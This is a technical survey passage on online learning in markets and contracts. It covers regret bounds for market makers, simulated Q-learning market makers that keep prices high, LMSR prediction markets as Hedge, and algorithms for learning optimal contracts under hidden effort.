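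Their algorithm starts with a bid of 0 and an ask of 1 and narrows the spread over time. It keeps a list of about √T candidate prices and always posts the lowest remaining bid and the highest remaining ask. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.7. If V is 0.45, there is no trade and the market maker sees V. If V is 0.2, the trader sells, so V is at most 0.3 and therefore no higher than any remaining candidate. Every round thus shows on which side of each remaining candidate V lies. The algorithm uses these data to estimate the distribution of valuations, and raises the bid or lowers the ask once the current one is clearly too cautious.

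If valuations and market prices are drawn independently each round and are independent of each other, regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, with no smoothness assumption. For a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the main term of the bound is about 31,000. The market maker needs only the average market price to converge, so Maran and Restelli can extend the result to mean-reverting prices, which tend to return to a long-run average, though with much larger constants.

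When market prices are adversarial, their average can keep changing, so permanently narrowing the spread is risky. Maran and Restelli's algorithm for this case posts a bid of 0 and an ask of 1 for about T^(2/3) rounds to learn the distribution of valuations. It then chooses the best quotes for the average market price so far plus a little random noise, which keeps the quotes from changing too often. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

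Vischi, Stradi and Marchesi (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book*, reduce this to √T, again up to logarithmic factors. They run one variant of Exp3 for the bid and another for the ask and, as in M3, swap the two prices when they cross. After each round, the market maker can work out what every grid price between its two quotes would have earned. Like Exp3, the algorithm divides each observed result by roughly the probability of observing it.

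A grid price lies between the two quotes unless both algorithms choose lower prices or both choose higher ones. If each algorithm chooses a price below 0.5 half the time and above it the other half, the market maker learns about 0.5 in half the rounds. The prices it rarely learns about are far from the usual quotes, so it rarely posts them. The extra noise from missing observations therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of grid prices, whereas in Exp3 it grows with the number itself. The market maker can therefore use a grid of √T prices.

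Valuations must still come from one fixed distribution. Vischi and colleagues prove that if both valuations and market prices are adversarial, regret is at least T/6, even when the market maker sees every valuation. The adversary repeatedly shrinks an interval, as it does against a bidder in a first-price auction. Quotes inside the final interval earn about 1/2 per round, but the market maker can earn at most 1/3.

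Up to logarithmic factors, the rates are:

| Valuations | Market prices | Sees only the type of trade | Also sees V when there is no trade | Always sees V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Independent draws | T^(2/3) | √T | √T |
| Independent draws | Adversarial | T^(2/3) with bounded density | √T | √T |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | T | T | T |

The results in the top two rows assume that the market price does not depend on the current trader's valuation, except where valuations have a bounded density. The √T results therefore do not cover the informed traders of the Glosten–Milgrom model. In the bottom row, a bounded density reduces regret to T^(2/3) because M3 still works.

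### Orders that stay open

In all these models with a trader in each round, a quote that nobody accepts disappears. On an exchange, it can stay in the order book until somebody accepts it. In *Regret Bounds for Market Making with Persistent Orders*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) study orders that stay open until they trade and that the market maker cannot cancel. An ask trades as soon as the price on the main market reaches it, and the market maker immediately buys the asset back on a second market. An adversary chooses both price paths, and the market maker sees both prices after every round.

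A higher ask earns more if it trades, but it may trade later, when buying back costs more. Many old orders may also trade at the same moment and at the same bad price. The algorithm for asks is a simple formula. If p was the last price on the main market and m the last price on the second one, the market maker asks

m + (1 − 1/t)·(p − m)

in round t when p is above m, and asks m otherwise. With p = 0.6 and m = 0.5 in round 10, it asks 0.59. Asking slightly less than the last price gives up some profit, but the order still trades if the price falls a little.

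Over T rounds, regret against the best fixed ask is at most about ln T + V + 2W, where V and W measure how far prices can still move against open orders. V is the sum, over all rounds, of the gap between the current price on the main market and the highest price still to come. W is the corresponding sum of the largest future price change, in either direction, on the second market. If both are zero, regret over a million rounds is at most about 14. With a slightly different formula for its own ask, the market maker can also be compared with the best ask for each separate round. The ln T term then becomes about 3√T, or 3,000 for a million rounds.

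Both V and W are often large. A single change of 0.01 on the second market, halfway through a million rounds, affects all 500,000 earlier rounds and makes W about 5,000. If the price on the main market alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, V is about T/10 and the guarantee is linear in T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid either term in the worst case. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when prices stabilize. It is still an open question how much the market maker would gain from being able to cancel orders.

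### Market makers that learn to overcharge

So far we have considered only one learning market maker, but Colliard and colleagues simulate two that compete for the same clients. The asset again pays 4 or 0. Each client wants one share and buys at the lower ask if it is no higher than her valuation. If the asks are equal, the market makers split the sale. Each market maker chooses its ask from 139 prices between 1.1 and 14.9 and sees only its own profit.

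Both use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of the profit from each price. After each client, the new estimate for the chosen price is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the profit just made. The algorithm usually chooses the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses one at random. It chooses at random 45% of the time after 10,000 clients and almost never after 100,000, which makes about 12,500 random choices in all, or 90 per price.

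Across 1,000 simulation runs with a million clients each, the final ask averaged 4.97, compared with a Glosten–Milgrom price of 2.68. Because prices must lie on the grid, the highest price consistent with competition is 2.8. Every run ended above 2.68, and in each run the two algorithms settled on the same price.

These algorithms cannot collude in the usual sense, because they do not remember past prices and so neither can punish the other for charging less. Prices stay high because the algorithms do not learn that charging less is more profitable. When both ask 5, each earns 0.30 per client on average, and one that asked 4.9 would earn 0.59. This difference is hard to detect because the profit from a single client at 4.9 is 0, 0.9 or 4.9, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Even an average over 90 clients would typically be off by about 0.14, and the rival's own experiments add more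 noise. When the researchers fixed one market maker's ask at 5, the other usually learned to ask 4.9.

An algorithm with sublinear regret could not stay at 5 indefinitely against a rival that also stays there, because its regret would grow by 0.29 with every client. The Q-learners can do so because they stop experimenting. More experimentation would lower prices, but the market makers have little reason to do it. A market maker that experiments more initially earns more by undercutting its rival, but the rival then learns to cut its own price, and both end up worse off. In HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive*, a 2026 summary of the study, the researchers estimate that the algorithms might need billions of trades to learn to compete.

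Noise also explains some results that standard theory does not predict. Adverse selection leads the algorithms to charge a smaller margin over their costs, because it makes large profits rarer, so profits vary less and the gain from undercutting is easier to detect. Adding more market makers lowers the margin gradually, although in theory two are enough for full competition. When the researchers made the payoff more variable after training, the average ask rose within a few hundred clients, but it did not change when they made the payoff less variable.

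These effects matter for market rules such as the tick size, the smallest step between two permitted prices. US regulators recently cut it from one cent to half a cent for some stocks to encourage competition. In the simulations, reducing the tick size from 1 to 0.1 raised the average spread, because the algorithms had more prices to test and tried each one less often. When the researchers increased the number of experiments to match, a smaller tick size lowered the spread.

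## Market makers for prediction markets

A prediction market trades securities that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning expects to profit by buying "candidate wins" at any price below 0.60 and by selling it at any price above. The price therefore serves as a forecast that combines what different traders know. When too few people trade for buyers and sellers to find each other, the organiser can run an automated market maker that always quotes a price for every security.

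The market makers in the previous section try to make a profit by learning a bid and an ask from traders' responses. The organiser of a prediction market is willing to pay for information, so it can accept a loss if it knows the limit in advance. It can then use a fixed pricing formula, the best known of which is the same as the formula in Hedge.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, introduced the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Suppose exactly one of N outcomes will happen, and traders hold qᵢ shares of outcome i. The market maker keeps track of a cost function

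C(q) = b · ln Σᵢ e^(qᵢ/b),

where b is a positive number that the organiser chooses. A trade that changes the holdings from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The price per share of a very small purchase is the slope of C:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(qⱼ/b).

These prices are positive and add up to 1, like probabilities.

With two outcomes and b = 100, both prices start at 0.50 and C is 69.3. Buying 50 shares of the first outcome raises C to 97.4, so the trader pays the difference, 28.1. The first outcome's price rises to 0.62. The next 50 shares cost 33.9 and raise the price to 0.73.

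The maker's loss can never exceed b ln N. The maker collects C(q) − C(0), where C(0) = b ln N, and pays out at most the largest qᵢ. C(q) is at least as large as that payout because the sum inside the logarithm includes e^(qᵢ/b) for every outcome. In the example, the limit is 69.3. The loss approaches this limit only if traders become nearly certain of the right outcome. For instance, a trader who buys 1,000 shares of that outcome pays 930.7 and receives 1,000.

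A trader who moves the price of the winning outcome from p to p′ makes a profit of b ln(p′/p). For the first 50 shares this is 100·ln(0.622/0.5) = 21.9, which is the payout of 50 minus the cost of 28.1. Paying a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened is a standard way to reward honesty, so a trader who trades only once maximizes her expected profit by moving the prices to her own probabilities. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) gives another reason for choosing the logarithm. It is the only rule under which a bet on one event, conditional on a second event, leaves the probability of the second unchanged.

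The choice of b determines how much information the organiser gets from traders and how much it may have to pay for it. With b = 10, the maker can lose at most 6.9, but a purchase of 50 shares moves the price to 0.99. With b = 1,000, the same purchase moves the price only to 0.51, but the maker can lose up to 693.

### Prices as Hedge probabilities

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, show how to turn a market maker into a learning algorithm. The learner runs a simulated market with one security for each action. If an action earns 0.6 in a round, the learner records a purchase of 0.6 shares of that action's security. Each holding qᵢ is then action i's total payoff so far, and the prices are the probabilities with which Hedge chooses each action. Buying one share multiplies an action's weight by e^(1/b), or about 1.01 when b is 100,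 so 1/b is the learning rate.

| Market maker | Hedge |
|---|---|
| Outcome i | Action i |
| Shares of i bought in round t | Payoff of i in round t |
| Shares outstanding, qᵢ | Total payoff of i |
| Price of i | Probability of choosing i |
| 1/b | Learning rate |
| Largest possible payout | Earnings of the best action in hindsight |
| Money collected | Learner's expected earnings, approximately |
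| Worst-case loss | Regret, approximately |

The last two rows are only approximate because prices rise during a purchase. The learner's expected payoff in a round equals what the trade would cost at the prices before it, whereas the maker collects slightly more. Chen and Vaughan prove that the difference is at most 1/b per round if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Adding these differences to the maker's maximum loss gives

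regret ≤ b ln N + T/b.

Setting b = √(T/ln N) gives a regret bound of 2√(T ln N), the usual guarantee for Hedge. With 100 actions and a million rounds, b is about 466. The standard proof for Hedge is the same argument applied to C(q)/b, the logarithm of the total weight.

### Where the match is only approximate

The learner's probabilities match the maker's prices exactly, but the payments differ because the learner must fix its probabilities before it observes the payoffs. If the 50 shares in the example arrive in a single round, the learner earns 25 while the maker collects 28.1. For small trades, this gap grows with the square of the trade size. If the same shares arrive one per round, the maker still collects 28.1 and the learner earns 28.03. The payments are therefore close when the payoffs in each round are small compared with b.

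*Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2013) describes a market maker that would match the learner exactly. It would post prices, sell any quantity at those prices, and only then update them. A trader who knew the outcome could easily exploit this by buying 1,000 shares at 0.50 and gaining 500. The learner is safer because its payoffs are at most 1 per round, but it still loses the second-order term in every round, so its regret grows like √T, while the LMSR maker's loss stays below b ln N however many people trade.

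Regret also compares the learner with the best action, whereas the market maker pays out only on the outcome that happens. The maker profits if traders mostly back the wrong outcome.

Chen and Vaughan suggest that the correspondence helps explain why prediction markets forecast well, since the pricing rule uses trades as training data and adjusts to them stably. This can be only part of the explanation, because the regret bound holds for any sequence of trades, including uninformed ones, so accurate prices still depend on informed traders.

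### Other cost functions

Hedge belongs to a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularised-leader. In a market, simply following the leader would put the price of the most popular outcome at 1 and move it to 0 as soon as another took the lead. The regularised version chooses the probabilities x that maximize

Σᵢ xᵢqᵢ − R(x),

where R is a convex penalty that discourages extreme probabilities. Chen and Vaughan prove that every convex cost function whose prices form a probability distribution is the maximum of this expression for some R, and that its prices are the x that achieve the maximum. The penalty b Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ gives LMSR and Hedge. The penalty b Σ xᵢ² gives a market based on the quadratic scoring rule, and the matching learning algorithm is online gradient descent.

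Abernethy and colleagues show that five conditions force a market maker's cost function to be convex and, apart from a technical condition, to have the form above. Splitting a purchase into parts must not change its total cost, prices must always exist, and buying a bundle must never make it cheaper. No trades may guarantee a profit, and traders must be able to move prices arbitrarily close to any belief. If R is continuous, the market maker's worst-case loss is exactly the largest value R takes when one outcome is certain, minus its smallest value anywhere.

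The family also includes automated exchanges for cryptocurrencies, as Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023) prove in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*. The exchange Uniswap holds reserves of two assets and accepts any trade that leaves the product of the reserves unchanged. It becomes a prediction market if the assets are the securities for two outcomes. One share of each pays 1 in total, so the pair is equivalent to cash. If the reserves are 100 shares of each, a trader who pays 28.1 in effect adds 28.1 shares of both and can take out 50 shares of the first. The reserves are then 78.1 and 128.1, and their product is still about 10,000.

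Here are three makers whose prices respond equally to small trades at 0.50:

| Maker | Penalty R(x) | Cost of 50 shares | Price after 50 shares | Price after 200 shares | Maximum loss | Regret bound, two actions, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 100(x₁² + x₂²) | 28.1 | 0.625 | 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| LMSR | 100(x₁ ln x₁ + x₂ ln x₂) | 28.1 | 0.622 | 0.88 | 69.3 | 1,180 |
| Uniswap | −200√(x₁x₂) | 28.1 | 0.621 | 0.85 | 100 | 1,410 |

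The last column uses Chen and Vaughan's general bound √(2BφT), where B is the maximum loss and φ measures how fast prices can change. Since φ is the same for all three, a smaller loss for the maker means a smaller regret bound for the learner. The quadratic maker's loss is low, but its price reaches 1 after 200 shares, and nobody has a reason to pay 1 for a security that pays at most 1. It also loses its advantage in the regret bound when there are many outcomes. Chen and Vaughan's bound for the quadratic penalty is N√T for N actions. With 100 actions and a million rounds, that is 100,000, compared with 4,300 for the logarithmic penalty.

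### Betting on rankings

The correspondence has been most useful when there are too many outcomes to list. Ten horses can finish a race in 3.6 million orders, and the LMSR formula adds up a term for each. Computing LMSR prices for bets such as "horse A finishes third" is intractable in general. Online learning researchers had already found ways to learn rankings without listing them all, and Chen and Vaughan report that one of these algorithms can approximate the LMSR prices.

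Abernethy and colleagues instead design a market for these bets. The maker keeps a table with one price for every horse and position, or 100 prices for ten horses, and requires each row and column to add up to 1. It finds the prices by maximizing the same kind of expression as above, with an entropy penalty on the table. For n horses the maximum loss is b·n·ln n, or about 23b for ten. Ten separate LMSR markets, one per position, would have the same maximum loss, but a bet on horse A to win would not lower A's prices for the other positions.

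For bets such as "horse A finishes ahead of horse B", even deciding whether a set of prices is consistent with some probability distribution is intractable in general. Abernethy and colleagues therefore allow prices from a larger set defined by a few simple rules, for example that the prices of "A ahead of B" and "B ahead of A" sum to 1. Traders may then occasionally find a guaranteed profit, but it comes from other traders who paid too much when their trades made prices inconsistent, so the bound on the market maker's loss doesn't change.

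### Learning how deep the market should be

The organiser normally has to fix b before trading starts. *Who Aggregates Information?*, a 2026 paper on LMSR makers that compete with order books, finds that an intermediate depth is most profitable under its assumptions, because a deeper market earns more from some trades but loses more to informed traders. The best depth may also change with the pace of trading.

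Changing b during trading can give traders a riskless profit. Suppose a trader buys 50 shares for 28.1 while b is 100, and the maker then switches to b = 10. The price jumps to 0.99, and the trader can sell the shares back for 43.1, making a profit of 15.

Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* by charging a fee that covers the largest amount by which the change could lower the cost function. With a complete switch like the one above, the trader would pay 43.1 when buying the shares. Their market maker blends M cost functions of different depths and shifts the weights gradually, which keeps the fees small. Its maximum loss exceeds that of the deepest market in the blend by at most (ln M)/β, where β is a parameter of the blend.

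An online learning algorithm chooses the weights. After each trade, it scores every depth on slippage, which is the second-order term from the comparison with Hedge, and on the most the maker could now lose. Deeper markets have less slippage but expose the maker to larger losses. The algorithm's regret against the best sequence of depths with a limited number of switches is of order √(T log T), provided one depth clearly dominates in all but a few rounds. In simulations with two LMSR makers, the blend became shallower when everyone bought the same outcome and deeper when small trades cancelled out. The guarantee covers only this score, and Nueve and colleagues leave open how it relates to traders' profits or price accuracy.

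Other recent work changes the second-order term, which is the fee a trader pays on top of the current price times the quantity. For the 50 shares in the LMSR example, the price times the quantity is 25 and the fee is 3.1. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) replaces this fee with one proportional to the square of the trade. The maker collects more and its worst-case loss falls, but a trader no longer wants to move the price all the way to her belief in one trade. Chen, Magauin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trade-Adaptive Aggregation of Probabilistic Financial Forecasts* that, for a given price rule, only the original fee gives her that incentive.

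They also point out that the quadratic fee is far too high when prices are near 0 or 1. At a price of 0.99 and b = 100, the original fee for 50 shares is about 0.1, while the quadratic fee is still 12.5. Their own fee adapts to the current prices and the size of the trade. In tests with synthetic forecasts, traders kept 96–97% of the surplus they had under the original fee. The fee also determines how repeated trades move prices towards a shared belief. The quadratic fee produces steps like those of gradient descent, while the steps under their fee approach those of the faster Newton's method as trades become small.

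None of these fees creates a fixed gap between buying and selling prices. A trader who buys from an LMSR maker and immediately sells back recovers the full cost, so the maker earns nothing. Cotton (2026), in *Non-Convex Market Makers*, analyses a charge of f per share, which turns a price of m into a bid of m − f and an ask of m + f. With a price of 0.62 and a charge of 0.02, the ask is 0.64, so a trader who believes the probability is 0.63 does not trade, and the price does not reflect what she knows.

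## Offering contracts for hidden effort

An employer often can't see how hard a worker tried, only the result, which depends partly on luck. In the standard model of this problem, the hidden-action model, a principal (the employer) commits to a contract that lists a payment for each possible outcome. An agent (the worker) then picks an action at a private cost, the action leads to a random outcome, and the principal pays the amount listed for that outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a brand that hires an influencer and must decide whether to pay a flat fee or tie the payment to views or sales.

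Suppose a worker can shirk, which costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.2, or work, which costs 0.3 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. If the principal pays t for a success, shirking gives the worker 0.2t on average and working gives 0.8t − 0.3. Working is at least as good for the worker when t is at least 0.5.

The principal's average profit is 0.2(1−t) when t is below 0.5 and 0.8(1−t) when t is 0.5 or more. As the payment rises from 0, profit falls from 0.2 towards 0.1, jumps to 0.4 at t = 0.5, then falls again. A principal who tried only small increases from zero would conclude that paying anything is a mistake. If the principal could observe effort, it would pay 0.3 for working and earn 0.5. Hidden effort therefore costs it 0.1 per round, which goes to the worker.

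In the repeated version, a new agent arrives in every round and picks their best action under the current contract. The principal knows what each outcome is worth but not the agents' costs or success probabilities, and it sees only outcomes. The benchmark is the best fixed contract.

### Paying a fixed share

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of the outcome's value. In the example, the payment t is such a share.

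The principal's profit can jump only upward as the share rises. A larger share gives the agent a larger stake in the outcome, so the agent never switches to an action with a lower expected value. Raising the share by w therefore reduces profit by at most w, the extra amount the principal hands over. With a posted price, the safe adjustment is instead a slight decrease. In the example, a share of 0.51 earns 0.392, while a share of 0.49 earns only 0.102.

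Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, use this property to learn which of about T^(1/3) evenly spaced shares is best. Each round, their algorithm offers the share whose average profit so far, plus a margin for uncertainty, is highest. Its regret over T rounds is at most 2T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3), or about 48,000 when T is one million, regardless of the number of outcomes and actions.

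No algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) in the worst case. Buying a task at a posted price is a special case of a linear contract, so the lower bound for posted prices applies. That argument needs many types of agent, but Zhu and colleagues show that a single type with many effort levels is just as hard. They choose the success probabilities and costs so that the agent moves up a level each time the share rises by ε, and the principal earns exactly 1/2 at each of these points. With ε = 0.01, the agent succeeds with probability 0.5 at a share of 0 and 0.625 at a share of 0.2. Slightly lowering the cost of one level lets the principal obtain it for a slightly smaller share, which raises profit there by order ε. The principal must then search for this more profitable share among about 1/ε candidates.

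Linear contracts are easy to learn, but they can leave money on the table. Dütting and colleagues illustrate this with three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7:

| Action | Cost | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| High effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The best linear contract earns 3 per round. A contract that pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others leads to high effort and earns 3.5. It does better because the outcome worth 1 is three times as likely under moderate effort as under high effort, so paying for it encourages moderate effort. With n actions, the best linear contract can earn as little as 1/n of what the best contract earns. However, the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that linear contracts give the best worst-case guarantee to a principal who knows only some of the agent's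 possible actions.

### Paying separately for each outcome

A general contract has m payments, one for each outcome. If payments have no upper limit, the best contract might pay a huge sum for some outcome, and a learner might not try large enough payments in time. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Optimal Contracts* that, without a limit, no fixed number of rounds is enough to find a nearly optimal contract. Most work therefore limits each payment to between 0 and 1.

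Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan were the first to study how to learn contracts. They had in mind crowdsourcing platforms, where a company posts many small tasks for a changing crowd of workers. Zhu and colleagues describe the algorithm as dividing the space of contracts into boxes and repeatedly splitting those that may contain the best contract. Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan assume that one of any two actions always makes better outcomes more likely, and they consider only contracts that never pay less for a better outcome, although the best contract sometimes does. Their guarantee also covers only a finite list of contracts, because they could not bound how much worse the best contract on a grid can be than the best contract overall.

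A grid is risky because raising a single payment can reduce both the agent's effort and the principal's profit. In the example with three outcomes, if the principal adds a payment of 0.1 for the outcome worth 1, the agent prefers moderate effort to high effort, and profit drops from 3.5 to 2.45.

Zhu and colleagues found that it is always safe to move every payment towards the value of its outcome. A 1% step changes the payments from 0, 0 and 3 to 0, 0.01 and 3.04. The agent still chooses high effort, and profit falls only to 3.465. The step brings the agent's interests closer to the principal's, so if the agent changes action, the new action is at least as good for the principal at the old payments. The principal can therefore lose only the small increase in payments.

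Small deviations from this direction are also safe, so each grid contract can replace a narrow cone of other contracts. Covering all contracts with such cones takes about (1/ε)^(2m−1) grid points for a rounding loss of ε. The resulting regret bound, of order T^(1−1/(2m+1)) up to logarithmic factors, was the first sublinear guarantee for all bounded contracts.

Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, lower the exponent to m/(m+1) and prove that no algorithm can do better, again up to logarithmic factors. Constants and logarithms aside, the improvement is large:

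| Outcomes m | Regret, Zhu and colleagues | Minimax rate | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01, Zhu and colleagues | Rounds until the average loss is 0.01, minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(4/5) | T^(2/3) | 10^10 | 10^6 |
| 3 | T^(6/7) | T^(3/4) | 10^14 | 10^8 |
| 5 | T^(10/11) | T^(5/6) | 10^22 | 10^12 |
| 10 | T^(20/21) | T^(10/11) | 10^42 | 10^22 |

An employer who grades work on a finer scale may find a better contract, but each additional grade multiplies the learning time by 100 at this accuracy. With ten outcomes, learning at the minimax rate would still take far too long for any real employer.

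### A coordinate without jumps

Ai and colleagues reach this rate by changing what the grid measures. They first remove one of the m dimensions. Adding the same amount to every payment costs the principal money without changing which action is best for the agent. A worker who gets 0.1 for failure and 0.6 for success has the same incentives as one who gets 0 and 0.5. The principal can therefore set the lowest payment to zero and learn only the m − 1 differences between payments.

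Ties complicate this step. At a difference of exactly 0.5, the worker is indifferent between working and shirking, and might work under the first contract but shirk under the second. The proof breaks such ties by moving the payments slightly towards the outcomes' values. In the example, paying 0.501 for success makes working strictly better for the worker and costs almost nothing extra.

The second step shows that outcomes respond to payments in a consistent direction. Let P(f) be the list of outcome probabilities when the principal offers contract f. For any two contracts f and g,

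(P(f) − P(g)) · (f − g) ≥ 0,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With two outcomes, this means that a larger bonus for success never makes success less likely. To prove it, note that the agent's action under f is at least as good for them under f as their action under g, and the reverse holds under g. Adding these two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves the formula. Averaging over types of agent preserves it.

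The third step combines payments and responses into one number. With two outcomes, let x be the payment for success minus the payment for failure, and let Q(x) be the probability of success that results. The Minty coordinate, named after the mathematician George Minty, is

z = x + Q(x).

In the worker example, payments of 0.499 and 0.5 are close together but lead to very different profits. Their Minty coordinates are 0.499 + 0.2 = 0.699 and 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the jump in profit now occurs between points that are far apart.

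Two contracts with similar coordinates must have both similar payments and similar success probabilities. If x and y are two payment differences, then

(z(x) − z(y))² = (x − y)² + (Q(x) − Q(y))² + 2(x − y)(Q(x) − Q(y)),

and the last term cannot be negative because responses are monotone. A small difference in z therefore means small differences in x and Q, and so in profit. An evenly spaced grid of z values can approximate the best contract, although an evenly spaced grid of payments cannot. With m outcomes, x, Q and z are lists of m − 1 numbers and the same argument applies.

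### Searching without knowing the responses

The principal does not know Q, so it cannot tell which payment has a coordinate of, say, 1.3. Ai and colleagues assign a small algorithm, called a simulator, to every grid value of z. Each simulator starts with a payment difference of zero. After its nth round it updates the difference by

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − (xₙ + Xₙ − z)/(n + 1),

where Xₙ is 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and it keeps the result within the permitted range. Apart from this limit, the rule sets x to roughly z minus the share of successes so far.

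If 70% of its rounds have succeeded, the simulator for z = 1.3 offers a payment of about 0.6, so the worker works and the success rate rises. If 85% have succeeded, it offers about 0.45, so the worker shirks and the success rate falls. The payment settles near 0.5 and the success rate near 0.8, as under the best contract.

Some grid values lie in a gap and match no contract. For z = 1, the payment also fluctuates around 0.5, but the worker shirks in about half the rounds and the average profit is only about 0.25. The principal has to learn which simulators do well.

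A master algorithm makes this choice. In each round, it runs the simulator with the highest average profit so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and pauses the others. Even a good simulator makes mistakes while its payment settles, and loses about √n in profit over its first n rounds. The margin is large enough to cover these early losses and random variation, so the master does not stop running a good simulator too soon.

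A grid with spacing ε needs about (1/ε)^(m−1) simulators. As with grids of prices, balancing the loss from the grid against the loss from choosing among simulators gives ε = T^(−1/(m+1)) and regret of order T^(m/(m+1)). With three outcomes and 100 million rounds, the spacing is 0.01 and the grid needs about 10,000 simulators, ignoring constants.

The result covers any number of actions, including infinitely many, and any mix of agent types, provided that the types are drawn independently from one distribution and agents break ties by a fixed rule. The principal also needs more than bandit feedback. It must see which outcome occurred, because each simulator uses the outcome to update its payments.

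The proven bound is far from practical. With two outcomes and a million rounds, one of its logarithmic factors, a cube, exceeds 120,000, so the bound is larger than T. If there are only two outcomes and failure is worth nothing to the principal, the best contract is linear, so the principal can use Zhu and colleagues' grid of shares instead. The new algorithm matters in theory for three or more outcomes, where no earlier method reached the optimal exponent.

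### Why more outcomes are harder

The lower bound extends the construction with many effort levels. One outcome is worth nothing and the other m − 1 are each worth 1. The agent has a separate effort level for each valuable outcome and an action for every combination of levels. Ai and colleagues choose the probabilities and costs so that no contract earns more than 1/2. They then lower the cost of one action by ε²/(16(m−1)), which raises the best profit by order ε.

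The agent chooses the discounted action only in a small region of contracts, so offering contracts outside it reveals nothing about the discount. There are about (1/ε)^(m−1) possible regions, and testing each takes about 1/ε² rounds, so a full search takes about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds. Choosing ε so that this equals the horizon T gives regret of order T^(m/(m+1)), as in the earlier searches for a bump.

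Zhu and colleagues had published a similar lower bound, of order T^(1−1/(m+2)), with a proof that uses m valuable outcomes plus a worthless one, or m + 1 in all. If m instead counts all the outcomes, the exponent becomes m/(m+1). For two outcomes this gives T^(2/3), which is consistent with the T^(2/3) that Ai and colleagues achieve. Reading m in the published formula as the total would give T^(3/4) and contradict their result.

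Ai and colleagues also identify an error in the proof that relabelling does not fix. Zhu and colleagues describe the region where the agent picks the discounted action as a box, with a separate range for each payment. At the lowest corner of the box, each payment is so low that the agent loses the full value of the discount on that payment alone. With two such payments and a discount of 0.001, the agent loses 0.002 but receives the discount only once, so another action is better by 0.001. The agent does not pick the discounted action under the contract at this corner, which was supposed to earn the extra profit. With only one valuable outcome, there is only one such loss, so the original proof holds. For more outcomes, Ai and colleagues replace the box with the set of contracts for which the total loss is at most the discount.

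Dütting and colleagues' survey still presents the earlier bounds as the best known. Its broader conclusion still holds, because the number of rounds needed to learn a general contract grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

### When the agent has fewer options

The hard cases need an agent with a very large number of actions. With three outcomes and a million rounds, the construction uses about 1,000, constants aside, and the number grows with the horizon. Simpler agents allow other rates, shown here up to logarithmic factors and factors that do not depend on T:

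| Contracts | Assumption | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | T^(2/3) |
| Linear | one type with n actions, n at most T^(1/3) | √(nT) |
| Any bounded | none | T^(m/(m+1)) |
| Any bounded | one type with a fixed number of actions | T^(4/5) |
| Any bounded | better outcomes more likely with effort, diminishing returns | T^(20/21) |
| Any bounded | two actions with known outcome probabilities, adversarial types | T^(2/3) |
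| Any bounded | two actions with known outcome probabilities, one hidden type | √T |

Under a linear contract, the agent receives a share of the outcome between 0 and 1. If the agent has n actions, these shares can be split into at most n intervals, with the agent choosing the same action throughout each one. As the share rises, the principal's profit falls linearly within each interval and jumps upward at each boundary. In the first example, the worker's choices give two intervals, which meet at 0.5.

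Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm for customers with few possible valuations works for any reward function of this kind, if all the jumps go in the same direction. They call the general problem "bandits with monotone jumps". If jumps could go both ways, the best choice could lie in an extremely narrow interval, and no algorithm would have sublinear regret. The rate √(nT) is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound because that bound requires about T^(1/3) actions, and √(nT) equals T^(2/3) when n = T^(1/3). If the agent may be one of d types, regret is of order √(ndT).

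**General contracts and few actions.** With n actions, the space of contracts splits into at most n regions with flat boundaries, and the outcome probabilities are constant within each. Discover-and-Cover, the algorithm in *Learning Optimal Contracts*, tries to map these regions. It offers the same contract many times to estimate the outcome probabilities, and treats contracts with similar estimates as leading to the same action. To locate a boundary, it runs a binary search along the line between two contracts that lead to different actions. It restarts the map whenever it discovers a new action or finds that two supposed actions are the same, which happens at most 2n times.

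Once the map is complete, the algorithm computes the best contract in each region, picks the best of these, and moves its payments slightly towards the outcomes' values. This move, again in the safe direction, protects the principal against small errors in the map. Finding a contract within ρ of the best takes about 1/ρ⁴ rounds. If the principal then keeps that contract, it loses at most ρ in each remaining round. The losses during and after the search balance at ρ = T^(−1/5), which gives regret of about T^(4/5).

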